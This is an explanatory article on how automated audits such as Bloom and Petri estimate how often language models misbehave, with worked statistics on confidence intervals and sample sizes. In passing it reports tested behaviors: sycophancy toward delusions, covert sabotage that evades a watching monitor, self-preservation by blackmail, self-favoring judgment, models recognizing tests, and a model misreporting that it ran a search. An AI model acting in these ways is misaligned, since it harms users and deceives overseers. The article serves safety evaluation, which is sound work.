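# Estimating rates of rare AI misbehavior from generated test scenarios

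## How automated audits produce a percentage

An automated audit is a test in which one language model examines another. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers questions, writes code and, when connected to other software, carries out whole tasks. These programs sometimes behave in ways their developers did not want. A model may encourage a user's delusions or, in a simulated company, resort to blackmail when its goals conflict with its operators' goals. A tester can find common faults in an afternoon of reading. Rare faults are harder to find but can still do harm, since one bad conversation in ten thousand comes to about a hundred in every million. Developers therefore want to know how often a model misbehaves as well as whether it can, and an audit gives them a percentage.

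Every audit involves a target model, an auditor and a judge. The target model is the one being tested. The auditor is a language model that invents situations for the target and plays the other parts in them, including the user and the software tools. The judge, usually another language model and sometimes a person, reads the finished transcript and decides whether the misbehavior occurred. Each invented situation is called a scenario, and one run of the target model through a scenario is called a rollout.

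Until recently, researchers wrote such situations by hand, so they could not write many. SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an AI agent can secretly sabotage a task while a second AI watches for it, has 17 environments, and DarkBench probes models for bias toward particular companies' products with 110 prompts. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bloom* that these tests take a great deal of researcher time and become less useful as they age. Test questions leak into the text on which later models train, so a good score may reflect memory, and more capable models outgrow the tests. A program that writes fresh scenarios on demand avoids much of this. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to design and generate tests for four behaviors. By October 2026, leading developers increasingly relied on automated auditing before releasing a model, according to Rosu and Wang's *Training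 Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Fixed tests remain in use, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "static evals" alongside monitoring and adversarial auditing.

### From a seed to a score

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Bloom as open-source software in December 2025. A researcher starts by writing a seed, a configuration file from which Bloom generates the entire audit. The seed describes the behavior in ordinary language and can include example transcripts that show it. It also specifies the model for each role, the number and variety of scenarios, the maximum number of turns, whether the target model has tools, and whether there is a simulated user. A seed can be very short. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the current version of the software, comes with one for emotional attachment that sets the number of scenarios at ten, restricts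 them to conversation, and describes in two sentences an assistant that secretly wants users to grow attached to it.

Bloom then works through four stages.

**Understanding.** A model reads the description and the examples and writes a longer account of the behavior, including how it arises and why it matters. It also notes what triggered the behavior in each example transcript. Bloom includes this account in the prompts of the later stages, which keeps the other models on topic and makes them less likely to refuse to write unpleasant scenarios.

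In the ideation stage, the auditor writes the scenarios. Each one specifies the situation, the simulated user, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), the environment, and an example of how the behavior might appear. For a seed about delusions, one scenario might center on a user who believes he communicates telepathically with his pet. The auditor is instructed to write situations that will bring out the behavior, so the scenarios are unlikely to resemble a typical day's conversations.

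During rollout, the auditor turns each scenario into a system prompt and opening message. It then answers the target model's replies as the user and makes up the contents of any file the model opens. The auditor adapts its approach and keeps trying to draw out the behavior until it succeeds or the turns run out. No real files, customers or payments are involved, so the tests are cheap and safe to run, but Bloom cannot capture behavior that depends on real consequences.

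**Judgment.** The judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target model showed the behavior. It can also score secondary qualities, such as how realistic the scenario was and whether the target model seemed to recognize that it was being tested. Another model, the meta-judge, reads the scores and summaries and writes a report on the whole suite, which is one batch of rollouts from the same seed. Gupta and colleagues compared the judge's scores with their own on 40 transcripts before relying on the judge.

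A threshold turns the scores into a rate. In Bloom's published results a rollout is flagged if it scores 7 or more, and

elicitation rate = flagged rollouts ÷ all rollouts.

Suppose ten rollouts score 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 6, 7, 1 and 9. Two reach the threshold of 7, so the elicitation rate is 20%. This rate treats the 6 the same as the 1s and the 7 the same as the 9. Bloom can also report the average score, here 3.2, which keeps some of the information that the threshold discards but is harder to interpret as a frequency.

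The cutoff of 7 is a convention. Gupta and colleagues counted scores of 7 to 10 as high when they grouped scores to compare the judge with human readers. In the current software, a model writes a separate scoring guide for each behavior, with descriptions for scores of 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10. A cutoff of 7 splits the 5–7 band, so two transcripts that fit the same description can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

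### The published benchmark

Gupta and colleagues released the software with results for four behaviors across 16 models from several developers. The four audits differed in ways other than the behavior they tested.

| Behavior | What the target model does | How the rollouts ran |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional sycophancy | Validates and worsens a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs | Five-turn conversations; two real examples in the seed; no extended reasoning for the target model |
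| Instructed long-horizon sabotage | Carries out a hidden harmful task while appearing to do a long, harmless one | 15 turns with simulated tools and no user; the system prompt orders the sabotage; two SHADE-Arena examples |
| Self-preservation | Resists shutdown or modification and puts this ahead of the user's goals | Five turns in a simulated environment with no user; one blackmail transcript as the example |
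| Self-preferential bias | Favors itself when it should be a neutral judge | A single turn; the auditor and judge know which model they are testing |

The sabotage audit differs from the others because the target model receives instructions to sabotage. A high rate there reflects the model's ability and willingness to follow a harmful order, but does not show that it would sabotage unprompted.

Gupta and colleagues generated three suites of 100 rollouts for each combination of model and behavior. Each bar in their charts is therefore based on 300 rollouts, and the whole benchmark on 19,200. Claude Opus 4.1 was the auditor and judge throughout, and it was also one of the 16 target models.

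The error bars show the standard deviation across the three suites. If the suites gave 40%, 43% and 46%, the error bar would be centered on 43% and extend 3 points each way. Bloom writes new scenarios each time it runs, even from the same seed, so the standard deviation indicates how much the result varies between runs. However, it is calculated from only three numbers, and if all three suites have no flagged rollouts, it is zero and the error bar disappears.

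Some results were very low. In the chart Anthropic published with the release, Claude Opus 4.5 has a rate of 0.00 for both delusional sycophancy and sabotage, 0.10 for self-preservation and 0.43 for self-preferential bias. DeepSeek V3 has the highest or nearly the highest rate on most behaviors, between 0.70 and 0.91. Kimi K2 Thinking has a rate of 0.02 for delusional sycophancy and at least 0.42 for every other behavior. A rate of 0.00 at two decimal places could mean zero or one flagged rollouts in 300.

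Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true rates to compare these figures with, so they tried an indirect check. They instructed a Claude model to show each of ten unusual traits, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects. They ran Bloom on both the instructed model and the ordinary one, with 50 rollouts per suite, and hid the instruction from the judge. Bloom separated the two models on nine of the ten traits. For the defense of objects, the rate was near 0% for the ordinary model and around 70% for the instructed one. The exception was self-promotion, and when Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model really did promote itself about as much. This is good evidence that Bloom can tell a model with a strong tendency from one without it. It is much weaker evidence that any single rate is accurate, and almost no evidence about how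 well Bloom measures a model that misbehaves one time in a hundred.

### Petri searches, Bloom counts

Anthropic released a related tool, Petri, two months before Bloom. Petri is meant to find problems that nobody has yet described. The auditor receives a short instruction for one scenario, such as to play a user in a manic episode, and from it invents the person, drafts the system prompt and steers the conversation. In the first published trial, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 such instructions and found cases of deception, subversion of oversight and cooperation with human misuse. The judge scores each transcript on many qualities; the current version of Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38, along with more than 170 ready-made instructions.

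When the target model resists, Petri's auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else, which Bloom's auditor can't do by default. Rollback helps find misbehavior, but it makes the share of transcripts with misbehavior a poor measure of frequency, because that share then depends heavily on how many fresh attempts the auditor made. Bloom instead generates many scenarios around one behavior and runs each one forward without rolling back. Its auditor still pushes for the behavior within a conversation, so the two tools differ in degree. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behavior and then Bloom to measure how widespread it is.

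In Petri, a "seed" is the instruction for a single scenario, while in Bloom it is the configuration for a whole audit. Bloom's meaning is the relevant one for a percentage, and both Gupta and colleagues and Meridian Labs advise citing every Bloom result with its seed.

*Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026), a January update, added 70 scenarios and measures to make tests harder for a model to recognize. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that development passed in May to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Anthropic said it handed Petri over to make it independent of any AI developer. Petri 3.0, released at the handover, splits the auditor from the target model so that researchers can adjust each one separately. An add-on, Dish, runs tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that a model has in real use. Bloom now runs on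 Petri, and researchers can choose one model to write the scenarios and another to act them out. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models sabotage AI research.

### Three flagged rollouts in 300

Suppose a developer uses Bloom to audit a new model for delusional sycophancy. The developer writes a seed, generates 300 rollouts (the number used for each bar in the published benchmark), and has a judge score them. Three transcripts score 7 or more, so the elicitation rate is 3 ÷ 300, and the developer writes in its safety report that the model showed the behavior in 1.0% of tests.

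A reader who sees only that line has a good deal left to ask:

- One percent of what? The developer counted rollouts, but the scenarios came from a particular seed and a particular auditor.
- With only three flagged rollouts, how far from 1.0% could the underlying rate be?
- Did the 300 rollouts cover 300 different situations, or a few dozen situations with small changes?
- Was the judge right about the three, and did it miss any among the other 297?
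- Would the figure have been 1.0% with a different auditor, or with longer conversations? Gupta and colleagues found that choices of this kind can move a rate substantially.
- How often do real users bring the model into situations like these?
- When developers have used tests to predict behavior in real use and then looked at the real conversations, how close were they?
- If the behavior occurred once in a million conversations, could anyone estimate its rate without running millions of tests?
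- What else would the developer have to publish for an outsider to interpret the 1.0%, or to compare it with another company's figure?
- How much can generated tests establish about rare misbehavior in the first place?

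## What the rate is a rate of

The developer's 1.0% is an observed share, 3 flagged rollouts out of 300. To define the underlying rate, we start with a single scenario, such as one the auditor has written about a man who thinks his dog reads his mind. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the target model might humor him in one rollout and gently correct him in the next. If the developer ran the scenario over and over, the share of rollouts with the behavior would settle at some value between 0 and 1, called the scenario failure probability, or p(s) for a scenario s. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the same quantity for a single query and calls it the elicitation probability. In a longer conversation the auditor's replies vary too, and p(s) averages over that variation. For now, we assume that the judge makes no mistakes, so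 it flags a rollout exactly when the target model misbehaved.

### One probability, two averages

An audit averages p(s) over many scenarios, and the result depends on how often each scenario comes up. A given seed and auditor produce some scenarios often and others almost never. Their probabilities, q(s), make up the audit distribution. Situations arise in real use with different frequencies, d(s), which make up the deployment distribution. Summing over all possible scenarios,

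audit rate = Σ q(s) × p(s)

deployment rate = Σ d(s) × p(s).

If the target model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, p(s) is identical in both lines and only the weights differ. The elicitation rate from a 300-rollout audit estimates the audit rate. Some invented numbers for delusional sycophancy show how far apart the two can be:

| Situation | p(s) | Share of audit scenarios | Share of real conversations |
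|---|---|---|---|
| User deep in a delusion | 4% | 20% | 0.01% |
| User mentions an odd belief in passing | 0.25% | 80% | 1% |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 98.99% |

The audit rate is 0.8% + 0.2% = 1.0%. The deployment rate is 0.0004% + 0.0025%, or about 3 in 100,000. Four in five audit failures involve a user deep in a delusion, while about six in seven failures in real use follow a passing remark. A developer who read only the flagged audit transcripts would get the wrong idea of which conversations cause most failures in real use.

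Gaps of this size occur in practice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), report rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on ordinary ChatGPT traffic and on a test made of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. For harassment, the test rate was 21.0% and the traffic rate was 63.4 per 100,000 replies, about 330 times lower. Harassment was three times as common as sexual content in the test, but less common than sexual content in traffic. For non-violent wrongdoing, the test rate was 0.0% and the traffic rate was 11.4 per 100,000 replies.

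Even a deployment rate should be reported with the deployment it covers. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and all use through OpenAI's API, so their figures describe only part of the traffic.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, using prompts built from the vocabulary of a second model. When they changed the second model, the estimates changed substantially. They therefore treat each probability as a property of the target model and the prompt distribution together, and call their results "controlled reference measures" rather than estimates of how common the behavior is in deployment. An audit rate is likewise a property of the target model, the seed and the auditor together.

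### Two models with a rate of 1%

An audit has two sampling steps. The auditor produces one of the scenarios it might have written, and then the target model produces one of the responses it might have given. With a single rollout per scenario, the developer sees only the combined result, and very different models can have the same misbehavior rate.

Take two extreme cases. Model A always misbehaves in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest. Model B misbehaves 1% of the time in every scenario. Both have an audit rate of 1%. The chance of catching each one at least once depends on how the tester spends the rollouts:

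| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One rollout | 1% | 1% |
| One random scenario, 100 rollouts | 1% | 63% |
| 100 independent scenarios, one rollout each | 63% | 63% |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. Repeating a scenario helps a tester find failures in model B, because each attempt has an independent 1% chance of failure. It doesn't help with model A, which fails on the first attempt if the scenario is one of the bad ones and otherwise never fails on it.

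The developer could not tell these models apart from its 300 rollouts if every scenario was new. Each rollout would have a 1% chance of being flagged with either model, so exactly three flags would be equally likely. The developer would have to run the same scenarios repeatedly to see the difference. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a method that splits the variation in test results into variation between questions and variation within each question. All of model A's variation is between scenarios, and all of model B's is within them. The report gives a less extreme, real example from two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On problems about tables of data, the models tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. On problems about logical fallacies, they were less consistent on each question,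 but their accuracy varied less from question to question.

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 Bloom scenarios five times. Some scenarios brought out the behavior in all or nearly all runs, others consistently did not, and the rest gave mixed results. But five runs provide little evidence about the scenarios that seemed safe. A scenario with a 1% failure probability has a 95% chance of producing no failures in five runs, so a model like B would look safe in almost all of its scenarios.

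The two patterns have different consequences for users. Imagine 10,000 people who each bring the same kind of situation to the model 100 times. Either model produces about 10,000 failures. With model A, about 100 people see a failure every time and the other 9,900 never see one. With model B, about 6,300 people see at least one. Retrying usually fixes a bad answer from model B but never fixes one from model A. Someone trying to misuse model B only has to keep trying, whereas with model A they have to find a prompt that works, which they can then reuse and share.

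The two models also need different fixes. Model A's failures have a trigger, so a developer can reproduce one on demand, add training examples that cover it, and rerun the scenario to check the fix. With model B, there is no particular input to block, so the developer has to change training more broadly or filter the model's answers. Fixes to model B are also harder to check, because a scenario that failed once will pass 99% of the time when rerun, even if the fix did nothing.

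### Worst query, frequency and aggregate risk

Because an average hides these differences, Jones and colleagues define three other measures and use them to forecast how a model will behave at a scale far larger than the test's. Each is a function of the failure probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of n queries.

- Worst-query risk is the largest of the n probabilities. It is the relevant measure when someone can find the most dangerous prompt and use it repeatedly.
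- Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. It measures how many queries bring out the behavior routinely.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when each query runs once: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). It suits behaviors so harmful that a single occurrence would be a disaster.

Behavior frequency is the easiest to confuse with the average rate, because "frequency" in ordinary speech means how often something happens. Models A and B show the difference:

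| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 1% | 1% |
| Worst-query risk over 100 queries | 100% if they include a bad one (a 63% chance), otherwise 0 | 1% |
| Behavior frequency, threshold 50% | 1% | 0 |
| Behavior frequency, threshold 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| Aggregate risk over 100 queries | 63% on average | 63% |

Model B's behavior frequency goes from 0 to 100% when the threshold moves from 50% to 0.5%, so a behavior frequency means little without its threshold. Aggregate risk, by contrast, is the same for both models. For n independent queries from one distribution with average rate r, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, regardless of how the failure probabilities vary among the queries. Aggregate risk can therefore be high even when no single query is dangerous, as Jones and colleagues found in their tests. In this formula, r should be the deployment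 rate. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number, which is not true of a Bloom audit.

Suppose a model misbehaves once in every million queries and receives a million queries a day. It is tempting to conclude that it will misbehave every day. The aggregate risk is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

At a rate of one failure per million queries and a million queries a day, the expected number of failures is exactly one a day. About 37% of days have no failure, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more, so the probability of at least one failure in a day is about 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives this probability as approximately 1 in a footnote, which is actually the expected number of failures. Multiplying the rate by the number of queries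 approximates the probability well only when the result is small. The result is almost exactly right for 10,000 queries, at 1%, but for a million queries it is 100% instead of 63%.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the work by Jones and colleagues, compares typical tests of thousands of examples with real use of up to billions of queries a day. A one-in-a-million behavior would occur about a thousand times in every billion queries. A test of 1,000 queries from the same distribution would have a 0.1% chance of catching it at least once, and a test of three million would have a 95% chance.

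### Turns, conversations and tasks

A rate also depends on its denominator. The developer's three flagged rollouts can give several percentages. Suppose the 300 rollouts came from running 60 scenarios five times each, every rollout had five turns, as in the published delusional sycophancy benchmark, and each flagged rollout contained one bad reply.

| Unit | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 3 ÷ 1,500 | 0.2% |
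| Rollout | 3 ÷ 300 | 1.0% |
| Scenario, if all three flags came from one | 1 ÷ 60 | 1.7% |
| Scenario, if they came from three | 3 ÷ 60 | 5.0% |

All four are correct, and a developer who wanted a reassuring figure would have some choice.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how the rate depends on whether users or messages are counted, though it concerns signs of distress in users and not misbehavior by the model. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The share of users is several times larger because a person sends many messages in a week and needs only one with such signs to count.

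For misbehavior, the standard conversion from turns to conversations is

conversation rate = 1 − (1 − turn rate)ᵏ,

where k is the number of turns. It holds if every turn has the same chance of a bad reply, if the turns are independent, and if one bad reply is enough to count the conversation as a failure. At 63.4 per 100,000 replies, the harassment rate for GPT-5.4 becomes about 0.63% of ten-turn conversations. Run backwards, the formula turns the developer's 1.0% of five-turn conversations into 0.2% of turns, in line with the table, and at that rate 3.9% of twenty-turn conversations would go wrong. The multiplication matters even more for an agent that carries out long tasks. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and a task takes 300 actions, about 3% of tasks contain a harmful action.

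Independence is the weakest of the three conditions. A model that misbehaves at every turn of 1% of conversations has a rate of 1% per turn and 1% per conversation, whatever their length. A model with an independent 1% chance of misbehaving at each turn has the same rate per turn, but it misbehaves in 4.9% of five-turn conversations. Even without independence, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is at most the sum of the chances at each turn, a limit that *TRACE* (2026), a study of safety in long conversations, derives from a standard result in probability. That chance is also at least as high as the chance at the worst single turn.

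*TAF-MED* (2026), a test of medical safety, provides real counts for checking the formula. In each of its 4,000 three-turn conversations, the user announces a plan to treat themselves and then asks follow-up questions. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. If the turns were independent, 87% of conversations would have contained at least one unsafe reply. The actual figure was 71.6% because the failures clustered. The 2,864 conversations with an unsafe reply contained 5,697 in total, an average of almost two each. Differences between conversations probably account for much of this clustering. The data pool several models, and among conversations that began safely, the unsafe rate at the second turn ranged from 21.5% for questions about obtaining medicines to 79.9% for questions that compared the user with other people.

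The *TAF-MED* results also show that the risk can change from turn to turn. A test that stopped after one reply would have measured an unsafe rate of 26.4%. The formula would then have predicted failures in 60% of three-turn conversations, well below the real figure. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measured the timing of failures more closely, using a simulated patience test where a model must keep waiting, minute by minute, instead of eating. GPT-4o-mini's risk was low and nearly constant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B mostly failed in the first two or three minutes, so extending their early rate to the whole test would overestimate the total. Llama 3.1 8B's risk peaked early and again after minute 14, so a ten-minute test would have missed the second peak.

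The last condition, that one bad reply is enough, depends on how the judge scores. Bloom's judge scores the whole transcript, and a model may take back something it said earlier. Gupta and colleagues found that self-preferential bias tended to fall when conversations went beyond one turn, because the target model could reconsider its first, biased answer. The conversion formula can't reproduce that drop, since it never gives a longer conversation a lower rate.

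## Sample size and confidence intervals for a low rate

The developer's 1.0% is based on three flagged rollouts, so luck has a large effect on it. If the audit rate is exactly 1%, an audit of 300 rollouts has no flags about 5% of the time and six or more about 8% of the time. This uncertainty can be calculated exactly if the rollouts are independent and the judge makes no mistakes. In real audits, scenarios resemble one another and judges err, so the intervals below are best cases.

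### The chance of catching a rare behavior

The aggregate-risk formula also gives the chance that a test catches a behavior. If each rollout shows the behavior with probability p, all n independent rollouts miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An audit of 300 independent rollouts has only about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of detecting a behavior that occurs in 0.1% of rollouts.

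| Rate of the behavior | 300 rollouts | 3,000 rollouts | 30,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

A behavior ten times rarer takes ten times as many rollouts to catch with the same reliability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to existing safety benchmarks. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would show no failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time. The largest of the eight test suites in the review, with 2,100 questions, would still miss the behavior 12% of the time.

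### What zero failures shows

Suppose the developer's audit had produced no flags at all. That would not show that the rate is zero, but it would count against any rate high enough to have produced a flag almost every time. By convention "almost every time" means 95%, so the highest rate still in play is the one that gives a 5% chance of no flags:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

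p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If n rollouts produce no harmful outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/n. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). For 300 clean rollouts, the rule gives a bound of 1.0%, and the exact figure is 0.99%. Zero harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 requests gives a bound of 0.57%. Kaur recommends publishing such a bound instead of only stating that no harmful outputs appeared. A rate shown as 0.00 in Bloom's published chart could mean zero flags or one flag in 300 rollouts, and the bound is 1.0% for zero and 1.6% for one.

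A sample size chosen on the assumption of zero failures is too small if even one occurs. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) reports how reliably a system reads very long event logs, counting a run as a success only if every event is right. With 299 runs and no failures, the lower bound on the success rate is just above 99%. One failure lowers the bound to 98.4%, and a plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 runs to keep it at 99%. To have an 80% chance of completing 299 rollouts without a flag, a model needs a true flag rate of about 1 in 1,300, which is far below the 1 in 100 that the test is meant to rule out.

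*KinyaMed* (2026) shows how much the required sample size depends on the true error rate. It aims to show that a system labels critical cases as routine less than 1% of the time. If the system makes no errors in the test, 368 cases are enough. A one-sided interval with 5% at one end would need 299, but *KinyaMed* uses a two-sided interval with 2.5% at each end. An 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1% requires 720 cases if the true rate is 0.2%, and 2,470 if it is 0.5%.

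### Four intervals for 3 of 300

With three flags the developer can estimate the rate as well as bound it. The interval in most introductory textbooks takes the observed share p̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n).

For 3 of 300, the standard error is 0.57 percentage points and the interval runs from −0.13% to 2.13%, which includes impossible negative rates. The formula treats the likely counts as a symmetric bell curve, but counts near zero are lopsided. It also calculates the standard error from the same few flags, so an unluckily low count produces an interval that is too narrow. With no flags, the interval has zero width, like the vanishing error bar in Bloom's charts. Three other methods avoid these problems.

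**Clopper–Pearson** works directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. For three observed flags, the lower end of the 95% interval is the rate at which three or more flags would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would.

The **Wilson interval** uses the normal approximation but calculates the standard error at each candidate rate p instead of at the observed rate p̂. For a sample of size n, the 95% interval contains every p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) of p.

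The **Jeffreys** method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The prior is Beta(½, ½), a default statisticians use when they want the prior to have little influence. After k flags in n rollouts, the updated distribution is Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

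| Method | 95% interval for 3 of 300 | Share of 300-rollout audits whose interval contains a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | −0.13% to 2.13% | 80% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.21% to 2.89% | 99% |
| Wilson | 0.34% to 2.90% | 97% |
| Jeffreys | 0.28% to 2.64% | 92% |

The last column shows how often each method's interval would contain the true rate if that rate were 1% and the developer repeated the whole audit many times. The textbook interval should contain it 95% of the time but does so only 80% of the time. The other methods come much closer to 95%, though their coverage varies with the true rate. Only Clopper–Pearson never falls below 95%, but its interval is wider. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents whose results vary from run to run, uses Clopper–Pearson for its formal guarantee and Wilson in practice. Clopper–Pearson is the safer default for a safety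 report, where an upper limit that is too low does more harm than one that is too high. The developer would then report 1.0%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%.

The Jeffreys prior also provides a repair for counts of zero. Its average after k flags in n rollouts is

(k + ½) ÷ (n + 1),

which turns 0 of 300 into 0.17% and 3 of 300 into 1.16%. Williams and colleagues applied this "Jeffreys smoothing" to their counts because their accuracy measures divide by rates or take logarithms of them, and both operations fail at zero. In samples of hundreds of thousands the adjustment hardly matters unless the count is close to zero. In an audit of 300 it can be the whole result, since a model with no flags gets 0.17% from the formula alone.

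### What an interval claims

The 95% describes the method. If many developers audited many models and each calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for the model audited. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report on driverless cars, explains that once the data are collected, a particular interval either contains the true value or does not, so it uses the term "confidence level" instead of "probability". Saying that the rate has a 95% chance of lying between 0.2% and 2.9% is a Bayesian statement, which needs a prior.

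The interval also accounts only for random sampling error, not for a judge misreading transcripts or for scenarios that are near copies of one another. It is an interval for the audit rate, so the deployment rate may lie far outside it.

Comparing two models' rates takes more data than bounding one model's rate. If the developer's next model has no flags in 300 prompts, the drop from 1.0% to 0.0% could be due to chance. If both models had the same rate, all three flags would fall in the first audit about one time in eight. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is only 23%.

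Ordinary intervals also assume that the developer fixed the number of rollouts in advance. A developer who wants to show that a rate is below 1% might run 299 rollouts and declare success if there are no flags. If there is exactly one flag, the developer might extend the audit to 473 rollouts and declare success if no more appear. Either test, with its size fixed in advance, would wrongly pass a model with a rate of exactly 1% just under 5% of the time, but the two together pass it 7.6% of the time. Allowing one more extension, to 628 rollouts with at most two flags in total, raises this to 9.3%.

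Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give an upper bound on the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure that testing has not yet shown. The bound holds at every sample size at once, so the developer can check it after each run and stop when it is low enough. The classic estimate of that chance, the Good–Turing estimate, is the share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once. If the developer's three flags were three different kinds of failure, the estimated chance of a new kind on the next rollout would be about 1%. If all three were the same kind, the estimate would be zero, which is one reason to want an upper bound as well. On records of real coding-agent sessions, Li and colleagues' bound was tighter than Good–Turing bounds, including one that made no correction for repeated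 checks.

### How many rollouts a rate requires

Bounding a rate is cheaper than estimating it. Kalra and Paddock give a formula for the number of failures a tester must see to estimate a rate within a fraction δ of its value:

failures needed = (1.96 ÷ δ)².

Estimating a low rate to within ±50% of its value with 95% confidence takes (1.96 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 15.4 failures, rounded up to 16. This formula relies on the normal approximation, which Kalra and Paddock use only for more than 30 failures. With 16 failures, an exact interval runs from 43% below the estimate to 62% above it. Keeping both ends within 50% takes 24 failures. Dividing the number of failures by the rate gives the number of rollouts needed.

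| Rate | Rollouts to bound it, with no failures | To estimate it within ±50%, normal formula (16 failures) | To estimate it within ±50%, exact interval (24 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 16,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 160,000 | 240,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 16 million | 24 million |

Relative precision depends only on the number of failures. The developer's audit has three, far short of either target. It would need to be about eight times larger to estimate a 1% rate to within ±50%.

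### OpenAI's detection threshold

Before examining real traffic for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues wrote down how rare a new kind of misbehavior would have to be for their audit to miss it. They derived this by extending the zero-failure calculation to an imperfect audit for several things at once.

1. They assumed that the audit would find any new type that occurred at least 10 times in the sample. They assumed nothing about rarer types.
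2. They allowed for up to 10 new types and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so each type can have a 0.5% chance of slipping through.
3. They looked for the rate at which a type would occur fewer than 10 times with probability 0.5%. The expected number of occurrences at that rate is about 20.
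4. The sample had about 700,000 replies, and 20 ÷ 700,000 is about 2.86 per 100,000.

The audit of real traffic found no new type. Under the assumptions, this rules out, at 95% confidence, any new type with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 or more. A type just below that rate would still occur about 2,900 times in every 100 million replies.

The threshold depends mostly on the first assumption, that the audit will notice a type of misbehavior that occurs ten times. If a single occurrence were enough and only one type were possible, the rule of three would give 0.43 per 100,000. Requiring ten occurrences raises that to 2.24, and allowing for ten types raises it to 2.86. If the audit needed 20 occurrences to notice a type, the threshold would be 4.8. The evidence that ten is enough is thin, since it consists of one behavior, "calculator hacking," in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator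 while acting as though it had run a search. A retrospective audit found it, but it was fairly common, and Williams and colleagues describe the evidence as limited. They also say that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula, the chance that it appears even once is about 10%.

### Why engineers gave up on testing alone

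Aviation engineers ran into this limit decades ago. Regulators wanted flight software to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA worked out how much testing it would take to show this, starting from the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight runs for about 10 billion hours between failures. A single failure would take 1.1 million years on average to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Because one failure is weak evidence, Butler and Finelli also designed a test, with error rates of 5% and 1%, to tell such a system from one ten times worse. The test needs three failures, which 10,000 copies would take 342 years to produce.

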